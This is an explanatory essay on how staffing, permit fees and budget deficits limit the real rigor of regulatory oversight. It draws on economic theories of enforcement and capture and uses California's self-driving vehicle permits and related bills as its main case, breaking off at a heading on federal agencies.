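# How budgets, fees and staffing limit the strictness of AI oversight

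## What oversight costs and how a shortage of staff weakens it

Regulatory oversight is the work a public body does to find out whether companies obey the law and whether their products are safe enough to sell or use. Some of it happens before a product reaches the public, when a company applies for a permit or approval, and the rest happens afterwards, through inspections, investigations and fines. Nearly all of it is skilled labour. Engineers, doctors, statisticians and lawyers read files, question the company, run tests and write decisions that may have to stand up in court, so most of the money goes on salaries. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay on the economics of law enforcement first published in 1968, cites a US presidential commission's figure that wages and salaries made up 85–90% of police costs. The share is unlikely to be far lower in an office that reviews applications,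 since it doesn't need to buy patrol cars.

A legislature can easily require more checking than an agency's staff can do, so rigor on paper can differ from real rigor. Rigor on paper is what the law or rule says the agency must check, how deeply, and with what penalty. Real rigor depends on the share of cases that someone examines, the depth of each examination, the examiner's independence from the company, and whether a bad result has consequences. Legislators can raise rigor on paper by amending a sentence, but real rigor requires money every year and qualified people who will take the job at the salary on offer. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring countries' AI policies, rates an oversight body's resources partly by whether the policy specifies dedicated funding and expertise. This is a sensible criterion, but a policy can score well on it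 even if the body's posts are unfilled.

The agencies that face this problem do different jobs. A vehicle permit office, such as the one in California's Department of Motor Vehicles, decides whether a company may test or operate self-driving cars on public roads, and charges a fee for the permit. A drug reviewer, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examines a manufacturer's evidence that a drug is safe and works before it goes on sale. Fees from manufacturers cover a large part of the cost of this review. An AI safety institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems, and reports the results to the government, the developer and sometimes the public.

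Some of these institutes have no regulatory power. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to share, but it cannot block a release, so its findings have limited consequences however good its testers are. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Regulators with legal power still need enough skilled staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act's enforcement ultimately depends on the authorities' resources and expertise.

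### Hours per case

Review capacity is the number of hours of qualified staff time that an agency has for its cases in a year. Dividing it by the number of cases gives the basic formula:

hours per case = (staff × working hours per person × share of time spent on review) ÷ cases

Staff figures here are in staff-years. A staff-year is one person's full-time work for a year, and it appears as FTE in US federal budgets and PY in California's.

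Suppose a hypothetical agency has 20 reviewers. Each works 1,500 hours a year, after holidays and sick leave, and spends 60% of that time on review. The rest goes to meetings, training, correspondence and court cases. This gives the agency 20 × 1,500 × 0.6 = 18,000 hours of review a year. If it receives 30 applications a year, it can spend an average of 600 hours on each.

Now suppose that the rule calls for a review that takes 1,500 hours. Thirty such reviews take 45,000 hours, and each reviewer supplies 900, so the agency must grow to 50 reviewers. Otherwise, it can decide only 12 cases a year at full depth, or do 40% of the work on each of the 30. Tightening the rule without raising the budget does not help. If legislators raised the requirement to 2,000 hours, the reviewers would still have only 600 hours for each case, or 30% of the required work.

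The other terms can matter as much as headcount, which is the one people argue about. If the agency relieved its reviewers of half their other duties, the share of time spent on review would rise from 60% to 80% and each case would get 800 hours, nearly what seven new reviewers would add. Legislators often add to those duties instead. *Competent Bureaucracy*, from the American think tank FAI, criticizes modern instructions to agencies for requiring new reports and meetings as a show of concern, all of which take up staff time. Turnover also reduces capacity without changing the headcount. Suppose four experienced reviewers leave and the agency replaces them at once. If each newcomer needs a year to become useful and takes up 200 hours of a colleague's review time, capacity falls from 18,000 hours to 13,600, or about 450 per case, while the budget still shows 20 staff.

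Staff hours can overstate or understate the rigor of oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity to oversee AI research and development (expertise, labour, monitoring tools) from the oversight achieved, because cost or negligence can lead an organisation to skip checks it could have made. A reviewer with better software, or one who has already seen twenty similar files, may also do in 600 hours what once took 1,500. A fall in hours per case is therefore a good reason to examine the reviews themselves, but it does not prove that they got worse.

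### What an agency does when the hours run out

An understaffed agency can let a queue form. The invented agency reviews 12 cases a year to the full standard and leaves 18 waiting, so after three years 54 companies are in line, which is four and a half years of work. Each review remains thorough, but the queue's effect on the public depends on when the review takes place. If a company needs approval before it may sell, the delay keeps the product off the market, which harms the applicant and anyone the product would have helped. Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* cites an estimate that gas sold across US state lines was 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. If the review comes after the product is already in use, the company carries on while it waits, so a long queue amounts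 to no oversight during that time.

Sampling keeps the depth of review but gives up coverage, because the agency examines some cases properly and only glances at the rest. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, mention a result by Lando and Shavell that concentrating enforcement on a subset of potential offenders may be worthwhile. In an invented example, an agency has time for 10 inspections a year and oversees 100 firms, each of which saves $400,000 by breaking the rule and faces a $1 million penalty if inspected. If inspectors choose among all 100, each firm has a 10% chance of inspection and an expected penalty of $100,000, so every firm breaks the rule. If the agency announces that it will draw all 10 inspections from 20 named firms, the expected penalty for those firms rises to $500,000 and they comply, while the other 80 still break the rule. The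 agency may have trouble defending such a list to the 20 firms on it.

Shortening reviews reduces the scrutiny that every application gets. Each one gets 600 hours, perhaps because reviewers read the company's own summary and skip the raw data. This response to a staff shortage is the hardest to see from outside, because every application still has a reviewer, a report and a decision on time. Only someone who reads the reports closely would notice how little review they are based on.

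Delegation means that the company, or an auditor it pays, does checks that the agency would otherwise do. If a case needs 1,500 hours and the agency has only 600, the auditor can supply the other 900. But the review is then less independent, and the agency has to spend some of its 600 hours checking the auditor's work. In some fields the agency has little choice but to delegate. McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models a regulator that cannot easily build its own expertise and learns about its field only by watching how the firm regulates itself.

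Last, the agency can wait for complaints, which costs least and works well for some harms. Polinsky and Shavell point out that victims who know who injured them can be relied on to sue if they have the right to, and that public enforcement is more useful when victims don't know. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car can name the operator. But if a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, a patient who has one because of the drug cannot tell that the drug caused it. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message may never learn which AI model, if any, wrote it. An agency that relies on complaints about harms like the last two will receive very few, and may wrongly conclude that little harm is occurring.

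### Why high fines cannot replace inspection

An old answer to a shortage of inspectors is harsher punishment for the few offenders they catch. Becker gave the idea its modern form. He argued that a person breaks the law if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The state can change that calculation by spending money to raise the chance of conviction, or by changing the size and form of the punishment. For Becker, the central question was "how many offenses should be permitted". In his model, enforcement costs more as the chance of conviction or the number of offences rises. With a fixed budget, more offences therefore mean a lower chance of catching each one, just as more applications mean fewer hours for each.

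In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk will violate a rule if its gain *g* exceeds the expected fine *pf*, where *f* is the fine and *p* is the probability that the state detects the violation and imposes the fine. For the company to weigh the harm *h* properly, the expected fine has to equal the harm, so the fine should be *h*/*p*. If a violation causes $1 million of harm and the state detects and fines one violation in ten, the fine should be $10 million.

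If the fine is below the highest possible level, the state can raise it and cut inspections so that the expected fine, *pf*, stays the same. Companies behave as before and the state saves money. Under these assumptions, the best policy is therefore the highest possible fine with few inspections, and thin inspection doesn't always mean failed oversight. The state does better still if it cuts inspections a little further and tolerates some violations. When the expected fine equals the harm, a company on the borderline gains about as much from a violation as it harms others, so society loses almost nothing by allowing it, while the state saves money on each inspection it drops.

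Higher fines can make up for less inspection only to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose that a violation does $50 million of harm and that inspectors catch one in five. The fine would have to be $250 million for the expected fine to equal the harm. If the company has assets of only $100 million, the expected fine is at most $20 million, and raising it to $50 million requires catching one violation in two, which takes far more inspection. Polinsky and Shavell add that if people dislike risk, the risk of a rare and enormous fine is itself a harm, so a lower fine with more inspection can be better. They also cite work suggesting that when the penalty is very high, juries convict less readily and offenders try harder to hide, both of which make punishment less likely. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that a change in the probability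 of punishment affects offending more than a change in its severity, though no prominent theory of the time explained it.

There is a further difficulty for agencies that approve products, and to my mind it is the main one.

Deterrence works on a company that knows it is breaking a rule. A drug reviewer's task is largely to find out whether a drug does more good than harm, which the manufacturer may not know either. No fine, however large, provides that knowledge, and a penalty doesn't help patients who have already taken the drug.

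### Why legislators may leave an agency weak

Legislators may not pay for staff even when staff are this important, and Huber and McCarty offer a reason in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*. They define bureaucratic capacity as the likelihood that officials can produce the outcomes they intend. In their model, a legislature passes a law that sets a range of permitted outcomes, a president signs or vetoes it, and an official carries it out. The official aims at some policy and misses by a random error of at most Ω. If the outcome falls outside the permitted range, the official faces some chance of a penalty.

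Low capacity, which here means a large Ω (the largest possible error), has two harmful effects. First, programs work less well. Huber and McCarty call this the efficiency loss, and it grows with the square of Ω, so doubling Ω quadruples it. Second, officials have less reason to obey the law, because when luck plays a large part in the outcome, aiming closer to the law reduces the risk of punishment only slightly. When the expected penalty is small, a law can move officials at most π/(θΩ) from the policy they prefer. Here π is the chance of detection times the penalty, and θ is twice the probability that the official's action settles the outcome, with no later correction by other branches of government. Doubling Ω halves that maximum distance. Legislators then have to leave the agency more freedom, and a new law is worth less to them.

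*Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), by the same two authors, draws the gloomier conclusion that politicians have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy, or other institutions such as courts, where bureaucratic capacity is low. That would explain how a staff shortage can last for years without anyone planning it.

Huber and McCarty's model is theoretical, though, and they leave the empirical test to others. Reading Ω as a shortage of reviewers also goes beyond the model, where large errors can equally come from corruption or from subordinates who do not turn up for work. And the model predicts fewer new laws where agencies are weak, which is hard to reconcile with strict laws that have no staff to enforce them. This is probably because legislators in the model care only about policy outcomes, while real legislators can also win credit for passing a law, whatever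 happens to it later.

### Hollowing out and capture

Hollowing out occurs when a rule stays in force but checks on compliance shrink or were never set up. Capture occurs when an agency's decisions shift away from the public purpose the legislature gave it and toward the interests of the companies it oversees.

Work on regulatory capture usually starts from Stigler's article, although the article doesn't use that phrase. Stigler held that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies want things that only the state can provide, above all control over the entry of rivals, and they offer votes and money in return. One of Stigler's examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler also found that US states in the early 1930s set tighter weight limits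 on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains.

The evidence supports the thesis only weakly. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese give another explanation for the truck limits. States with long railway hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, and heavy trucks are less dangerous on empty roads. They add that the deregulation of airlines and trucking within a decade of Stigler's article was hard to reconcile with its emphasis on barriers to entry.

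Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily, and they set a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Neither motive nor benefit to the industry is enough, and the benefit can also result from drift, coincidence or mistakes. They accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases.

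Some well-known examples of capture do not meet this standard. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the last chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter review the US radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, a textbook example of capture by existing stations. Research for the book found essentially no evidence of capture, and every major interest group, including listeners, backed the decision. The case of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is more mixed. Industry did pressure the agency, but voters and legislators also pushed it in the industry's direction and gave it aims that may have been incompatible. Moss and Carpenter also warn that a regulator that needs specialised information from companies can look captured even when it is serving the public as well as it can.

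That warning applies fully to an understaffed agency. Its record looks much like that of a captured one, with few refusals, few penalties, short reports and heavy use of the company's own data, but the causes and remedies differ. More reviewers should make an understaffed agency's reviews thorough again, whereas in a captured agency they may produce longer reports that reach the same decisions. Delay is a useful clue to understaffing, since an agency without enough staff tends to be slow as well as superficial, and slowness hurts applicants. It isn't proof, because a captured agency can also hurt applicants in ways that benefit existing companies, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's refusals suited the airlines that were already flying.

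A staff shortage can itself be a form of capture. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where organised firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend, including by weakening enforcement. If companies lobby to keep an agency's budget too small for it to inspect them, the agency is both hollow and captured. If a legislature cuts every department in a recession, the agency is only hollow, even though the companies benefit just as much. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of who asked for the cut and why, which can't be found in the agency's decisions. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests the statute as one possible measure of the public interest. On that measure, a gap between rigor on paper and rigor in practice can help to show that policy has shifted, but the industry's part in the shift would still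 have to be proved.

An 1892 letter shows why a company might prefer a weak agency to none. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. The courts had by then limited the Commission's functions, and Olney wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Writers on regulatory capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is weaker evidence than those writers suppose, because it records what one observer with a stake in the matter expected of the Commission, not what the Commission did.

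*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in US states, quotes an interviewee who said that officials had paced some commitments to match the available staff, because the commitments would take "too much effort and human capacity". Other writers see such policies as symbolic, or as the work of vendors and of politicians who want growth. The study does not choose between these explanations, and argues that limited capacity, the politics of growth and industry influence can all operate together.

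## Flat permit fees and a fund in deficit: self-driving vehicles in California

In 2012 California's legislature gave responsibility for self-driving vehicle permits to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also registers cars and issues driving licences. The DMV wrote rules for testing with a human driver in 2014 and for driverless vehicles in 2018, and in April 2026 it made its largest changes to those rules since. Companies must now send far more information, which the department has to read. It did not raise its permit fees to pay for the extra work, so nearly all of the cost falls on a state fund that has run a deficit since the 2021–22 fiscal year.

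### Permit stages and the 2026 rules

A company starts with a permit to test its vehicles with a safety driver at the wheel. It can then apply for a permit to test without a safety driver, and finally for a deployment permit, which allows commercial use. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the California Public Utilities Commission. Only Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has permission for full commercial service, and by September 2025 it was providing more than a million rides a month in the state.

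Until 2026 a company could move up a stage without driving a set number of test miles. Now a car or van needs 50,000 test miles at each stage, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. A truck over 10,000 pounds, which the old rules banned altogether, needs 500,000 miles at each stage, but up to 400,000 of those may be driven in other states.

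A mileage minimum costs little to enforce, since an official only has to compare a total with a threshold. Ten cars that each cover 100 miles a day will reach 50,000 miles in 50 days, but serious crashes are too rare for that mileage to show much about them. According to the California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026), Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 127 million miles nationally by September 2025, with two recorded deaths, and that was still too little data to settle whether Waymo is safer than a human driver.

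Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case, a document in which the manufacturer explains why its hardware, software and operations are safe enough. Judging one takes expertise, because no single safety standard covers automated driving and the DMV does not prescribe a method. Each company describes the standards and methods it chose, and the reviewer has to understand all of them. The DMV must also approve any applicant that meets the requirements, so to refuse one, a reviewer has to find that the safety case falls short, and the company's engineers will probably dispute that finding.

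The new rules also change what companies report once they have a permit. During testing, companies used to file one report a year on disengagements, when the system shut off or a human took over. At a hearing in June 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), an industry representative said the new reports are due monthly during testing and quarterly during deployment. They cover system failures, miles travelled, hard braking (during testing only) and immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without human help. For 30 testing companies, that means 360 monthly sets of reports a year instead of 30 annual reports. Many will be short, but someone still has to review them all to find the important ones.

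Police officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a self-driving vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. Unlike a traffic ticket, the notice carries no set penalty. At the hearing, DMV official Miguel Acosta was asked whether the department had an objective standard for acting on notices. He replied that staff would investigate every one and judge it on its facts. The staff time this requires will depend on how many notices the police write. It is also unclear how the DMV would find out about a notice that a company failed to pass on. Acosta said the police must also send the DMV a copy, but the California Assembly Transportation Committee had written that they need not.

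The DMV can now restrict a permit without taking it away. It can cut the size of a company's fleet, limit the places, hours or weather in which it operates, or require a safety driver. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing that it has fixed the problem. These powers are more useful than suspension alone, but they also create more work for staff, who have to decide which restriction fits the incident, check that the company obeys it and assess the evidence for removing it.

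In a press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV called its autonomous vehicle rules the most comprehensive in the country. This is probably right about how strict the rules are on paper. An industry representative told legislators that no other state has phased permits or mileage thresholds, and that other states require only crash reports.

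### Who reads the reports

The Assembly committee's paper describes the new rules in detail but does not say how many staff will apply them. The California state budget's *Department of Motor Vehicles* summary groups positions under broad headings, such as driver licensing (about 2,490 positions in 2024–25) and driver safety (about 1,210), so a self-driving unit of ten or even fifty people would not show up separately.

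The DMV also hires outside consultants. When Tesla demonstrated its driver assistance software to the department, Acosta wrote to the company that consultants "assist us with our ongoing examination of the technology", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims*. Hiring consultants is a sensible way to cover a shortage of specialists, though they may take what they learn about a company with them when their contracts end.

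The DMV's cost estimate gives a rough idea of the staff it expected to add. In its notice of the proposed rules, California DMV (2025) estimated the added cost at $2.4 million in the first year and $2.2 million a year after that. For another bill, the DMV estimated the cost of a mechanical engineer at $200,000 a year. At that rate, $2.2 million would pay for 11 engineers if none of it went on computer systems or contracts. If each engineer worked 1,500 hours a year and spent 60% of that time on review, together they would provide 9,900 hours of review a year, or nearly 250 for each of the 40 permits the DMV counted in 2025. That should be enough to read a safety case carefully and follow up the occasional incident, but not to repeat much of the manufacturer's analysis. The estimate was therefore not absurdly low for the job, though the DMV may not get the money.

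Between the proposal and the final rules, the DMV also reduced the amount that its staff would have to read. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records several such changes, most of them after comments from companies and other interested parties:

- A manufacturer must describe how its evidence supports the safety case, but need not submit all of the evidence, which the DMV said "may be highly technical and voluminous".
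- Truck companies no longer have to list every route they will use, because keeping the lists up to date would burden them as they grow.
- Disengagement reports, which the DMV had at first planned to require monthly, are gone.
- Testing permits still last two years, as before. The DMV had proposed a different term.

The stated reasons for these changes do not include staff shortages, and there is a good argument for dropping disengagement reports. Companies reported 9,315 disengagements over about 9 million miles in 2025, but the data did not distinguish between a safety driver preventing a collision and a car stopping for an object in the road. Reports of system failures should be more informative. The change to the safety case is harder to defend. A reviewer who sees only the manufacturer's description of its evidence cannot easily tell if a test was badly designed or an unfavourable result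 is missing. The DMV can ask for specific information about an incident, but by then the vehicle is on the road.

### What the fees bring in

A new or renewed permit for driverless testing costs $3,600, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. The 2025 notice counted 31 manufacturers testing with a driver and six without. If all 37 permits cost the same and each lasts two years, the yearly income is

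37 × $3,600 ÷ 2 = $66,600.

This is about 3% of the $2.2 million the new rules add to the DMV's yearly costs, not counting what it already spent on self-driving vehicles. To cover the added cost, the DMV would have to charge about $119,000 for each two-year permit, 33 times the present fee. This calculation leaves out deployment permits, but only three companies held one, and each would have to pay about $711,000 a year to cover the shortfall.

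Changing a driverless testing permit costs $70, even when the change is substantial, such as a new area of operation, a new type of road or a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. The DMV says that changes to where and how a vehicle operates need a substantive review. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and works 1,500 hours, or about $133 an hour, $70 pays for about half an hour of that review and the full $3,600 fee pays for 27 hours.

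A flat fee also doesn't grow with the regulator's workload. A company with three test cars pays as much as one with hundreds, and income falls when companies merge or give up, even if the remaining ones drive more. The number of permits to test with a driver once reached 58. By June 2026 it had dropped to 27, according to DMV testimony, although the committee paper for the same hearing lists 36. With 27 permits, the income in the example falls to $59,400.

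The DMV reasoned that manufacturers would not find the fees prohibitive because the fees were not going up. It also estimated that manufacturers would spend $6.8 million a year complying with the new reporting requirements. By the DMV's estimates, companies will spend about three times as much producing data as the department will spend on all its added work, including reading that data. Charging them the full $2.2 million would raise their compliance costs by about a third. A small start-up might struggle to pay an equal share of that sum, which is a reason to vary the fees by company size but doesn't justify leaving 97% of the cost to other people.

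### The Motor Vehicle Account

Those other people are mostly ordinary car owners. The DMV and the California Highway Patrol, the state's traffic police, get most of their money from the Motor Vehicle Account. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2025-26 Budget* (2025) put the account's revenue for that year at about $5 billion, including more than $4 billion from vehicle registration fees. The state constitution limits most of this money to administering and enforcing the laws on vehicle use and to certain other transport activities.

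The account's spending has grown faster than its income. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, blamed more staff and higher pay at the Highway Patrol, the issuing of licences that meet federal identity standards, and repayments on a pension loan. It forecast a shortfall of $87 million in 2025–26, rising to $1.9 billion by 2029–30 if the state did nothing. The state then made a one-time transfer of $166 million into the account from two environmental funds. By May 2026, the governor's budget forecast that the account would be insolvent as soon as 2028–29.

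Self-driving vehicles contribute almost nothing to the account's deficit. The DMV estimates that the new rules will cost it $2.2 million a year, about 0.04% of the account's revenue, and the state could easily find that money if it wanted to. But the money has to come through the yearly budget, where the DMV's request competes with police salaries, and the governor's administration has said that it will "continue to limit new workload or initiatives" that depend on the account. The legislature may grant less than the DMV estimates it needs. If it grants half, companies will still have to file all the required reports, but the DMV will have about half as many new staff to read them.

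The DMV adopted its rules while the fund was in deficit, so the deficit does not make rulemaking impossible. Still, permit fees that covered the cost of the work would make the DMV's unit much less vulnerable to a deficit that began with pay and pensions for staff outside the unit.

### What fiscal notes did to stricter bills

Before the full chamber votes on a costly bill, appropriations committee staff write a fiscal note estimating what the bill would cost the government. In three recent notes on vehicle bills, staff warn about the state of the Motor Vehicle Account. SB 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese, had the highest estimated cost of the three. It dealt with cars that stall or get in the way of emergency services.

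During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they waited 53 minutes. SB 1246 would have required companies to keep technicians close enough to reach an incident within ten minutes. The Highway Patrol would have certified the technicians, set training standards and approved a manual override system for each vehicle. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a staff note dated 4 May, reports that the Highway Patrol expected to need 61 staff-years and about $17 million a year. The bill allowed the Highway Patrol to charge fees, but committee staff thought these were unlikely to cover the full cost.

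Ten days later the committee adopted amendments, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee revised its estimate of the Highway Patrol's cost to an unknown amount, "likely in the millions". The governor signed a much-changed bill on 30 September. The table tracks the bill's main requirements, using the summary of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

| Requirement | March 2026 | After 14 May 2026 | As signed |
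|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying technicians | Highway Patrol certifies them | Dropped | No certification in the summary |
| Reaching an incident | Within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, 90% of the time | DMV to set guidelines on reasonable times by July 2028 |
| Remote staff | At least one for every three robotaxis | At least one for every five | Enough communications capacity for the busiest moment |
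| Training materials | Highway Patrol sets standards and approves them | Highway Patrol sets standards | State police training commission approves them and may charge fees |

The committee gave no reasons for the May amendments. Cost to the government may explain some of the ways they weakened SB 1246, but not all. Certification was the first item on the Highway Patrol's list of major costs, and removing it made the bill cheaper for the state, so the fiscal note is a likely explanation for that change. But companies would have paid for the extra remote staff, and requiring one for every five cars instead of one for every three saved the Highway Patrol little or nothing. The longer response time also mainly helped companies.

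The final law also divides the work among several public bodies. The police training commission can charge fees to cover its reasonable costs. City and county lawyers can sue companies for certain violations, and any penalties go to the city or county that brings the case, which gives local governments a reason to enforce the law without waiting for the Highway Patrol to hire more staff. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported three days after the signing that the state's new penalties apply when a vehicle blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. Local enforcement is weaker where resources are limited. San Francisco has many incidents and a large legal office, but a small county may lack both. The DMV will have more data to process because companies must send it quarterly figures on response times and emergencies,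 and it must publish summaries. The law takes effect in July 2028, at the start of the fiscal year in which the governor's budget staff expect that the Motor Vehicle Account could become insolvent.

AB 33, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, would have banned driverless delivery of goods to homes and businesses and required the DMV to study the technology's effects on safety and jobs. The DMV estimated the cost at about $1.23 million a year for five years, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 33 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025). Of this, $750,000 a year was for outside experts and project managers and $475,000 was for the department's own staff. The DMV did not expect fines to bring in much. Committee staff said it was unclear how the DMV would learn of an illegal delivery and suggested that it could rely on police notices.

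The same note also covers the state's air pollution agency, which AB 33 would have required to advise the DMV. On an earlier bill with similar requirements, the agency had said the cost was minor and it could absorb it. This time it asked for $283,000, for one staff-year and some support, because it could no longer fit the work in. "Minor and absorbable" is a common phrase in fiscal notes, and each time it is used, an agency takes on work without adding staff. Even if no single bill looks expensive, the agency eventually has no spare staff time.

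In May 2026 AB 33 was on the Senate's inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. Cost is not an obvious reason. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two earlier bills by the same author, in 2023 and 2024, that would have kept human operators in heavy trucks. The passages of his veto messages that committee staff quoted discuss innovation, jobs and whether existing law is sufficient, but do not mention money.

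A still cheaper bill, SB 572, would have required carmakers to report crashes involving driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot to the DMV if the federal government stopped collecting those reports. The DMV wanted $300,000 a year for a reporting system and $200,000 for an engineer to review the data, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 572 (Gonzalez)* (2025). The bill had no fee to cover this, and the committee's staff cited the Legislative Analyst's warning that the account could be $1.4 billion in deficit by 2028–29. *SB 572 (Gonzalez)* also mentions AB 3061, a 2024 bill that would have required more data from self-driving companies. Newsom vetoed it because its timetable was infeasible and the DMV was already writing rules on similar matters.

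The three vetoes therefore give little support to the idea that running costs cause strict bills to fail in California. SB 1246 is stronger evidence, because it lost its most expensive duty for the state soon after the cost estimate came out, and then became law. A fiscal note can have this effect even if nobody cites it, since an author who wants a bill to pass will look for the costly parts and remove them. But not every such cut is a loss of safety. The Highway Patrol's programme would have needed more than five times the staff that the DMV could hire with $2.2 million, and nobody had shown that certifying technicians was the best use of 61 people.

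### Enforcement before 2026: money or missing powers?

DMV officials told legislators in June 2026 that the department had issued three revocations and 14 suspensions since 2014, which is only about one or two actions a year. In its paper for the same hearing, the Assembly committee counted only two actions against manufacturers, those involving Pony.ai and Cruise. Repeated orders against the same companies may explain some of the difference but hardly all of it.

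In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's driverless permit. Federal investigators later found that a tiny rounding error had made the software register a false loss of location and shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the DMV let the company return in late 2022 with a safety driver, then suspended it again over violations involving its test drivers. The DMV appears to have had enough staff to act, but it also appears to have depended on federal engineers for at least part of the explanation.

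In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, blocked emergency workers, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. Days earlier, the Public Utilities Commission had let Cruise expand its paid service there to all hours. The DMV's rules allowed it to suspend or revoke a permit but, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, gave it no milder option. The department instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

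On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permits, and General Motors later ended the robotaxi service.

More money would not have given the DMV more options in August 2023. Its staff knew about the incidents and had time to negotiate, but had no legal way to order the smaller fleet they wanted. Cruise agreed to the reduction, probably because it knew the alternative was suspension. The 2026 rules let the DMV order such a reduction. The old rules may have been less rigid than the Assembly committee thought. Before the new rules took effect, the California Senate Transportation Committee wrote that the DMV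 could already limit where and when permit holders operate, though such limits may have applied to the terms of a new permit and not to punishment after an incident.

The DMV also lacked information because its rules did not require companies to report it, so additional reviewers would have had little to review. Companies with a deployment permit had no duty to report crashes to the department, although it received some crash data anyway. A lawyer for consumer groups said at the hearing that the Cruise collision was therefore exempt from reporting. The DMV learned of vehicle immobilizations only from social media and news reports.

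Yet the DMV itself had written the rules that lacked these powers. When Newsom vetoed the first truck bill in 2023, he argued that existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate heavy self-driving vehicles. If the same was true of robotaxis, the DMV could have given itself the power to restrict fleets years earlier. It did so two years and eight months after the Cruise incidents of August 2023. Writing rules takes staff as well as legal authority, so the unit's small size may explain part of the delay. But the DMV also held workshops, a public hearing and three rounds of formal comment, which a larger staff would not have shortened by much.

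The paused video is the one part of the Cruise case where capacity might have made a direct difference. An agency with its own crash investigators, who routinely ask for the full recording, would be harder to mislead. But the DMV had no formal process for requesting such information until 2026, so even here the effects of law and staffing are hard to separate.

The DMV's case against Tesla is evidence that the agency can sustain a long legal fight. In 2022 it filed a complaint that the name "Full Self-Driving" misled customers, because the software needs constant human supervision. A judge agreed in late 2025. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name, which the DMV accepted, but the company is now suing to overturn the ruling. It took three years to get one word added, but a captured agency would be unlikely to bring such a case against one of the best-known companies in the country, and the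 DMV could not have finished it without money for lawyers.

Since April 2026, companies have been able to apply to test and deploy heavy trucks in California with nobody on board, but the Highway Patrol was not ready to inspect them when applications opened. These trucks must stop at its weigh stations like any others. In June, Tye Meeks of the Highway Patrol told legislators that officers were ready to inspect self-driving trucks with test drivers but "not currently prepared" for trucks without them, because they still had to work out where the trucks would pull off and how to examine them. A company must first complete 500,000 miles with a driver, which gives the Highway Patrol some time, though perhaps not much. If a company has already driven 400,000 of those miles in Texas, ten trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year could finish the remaining 100,000 in California in a little over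 five weeks.

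## Yearly budgets and sudden cuts at two US federal bodies

Congress decides each year how much the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may spend. Neither can draw on fees from the companies it watches, as the Food and Drug Administration's drug reviewers can. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, sets standards for equipment such as brakes and seat belts and can order a recall when a car proves dangerous. The federal government does not issue permits for self-driving cars, which is one reason California's permits matter so much. CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models with their developers' consent.

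### Planning on one year's money

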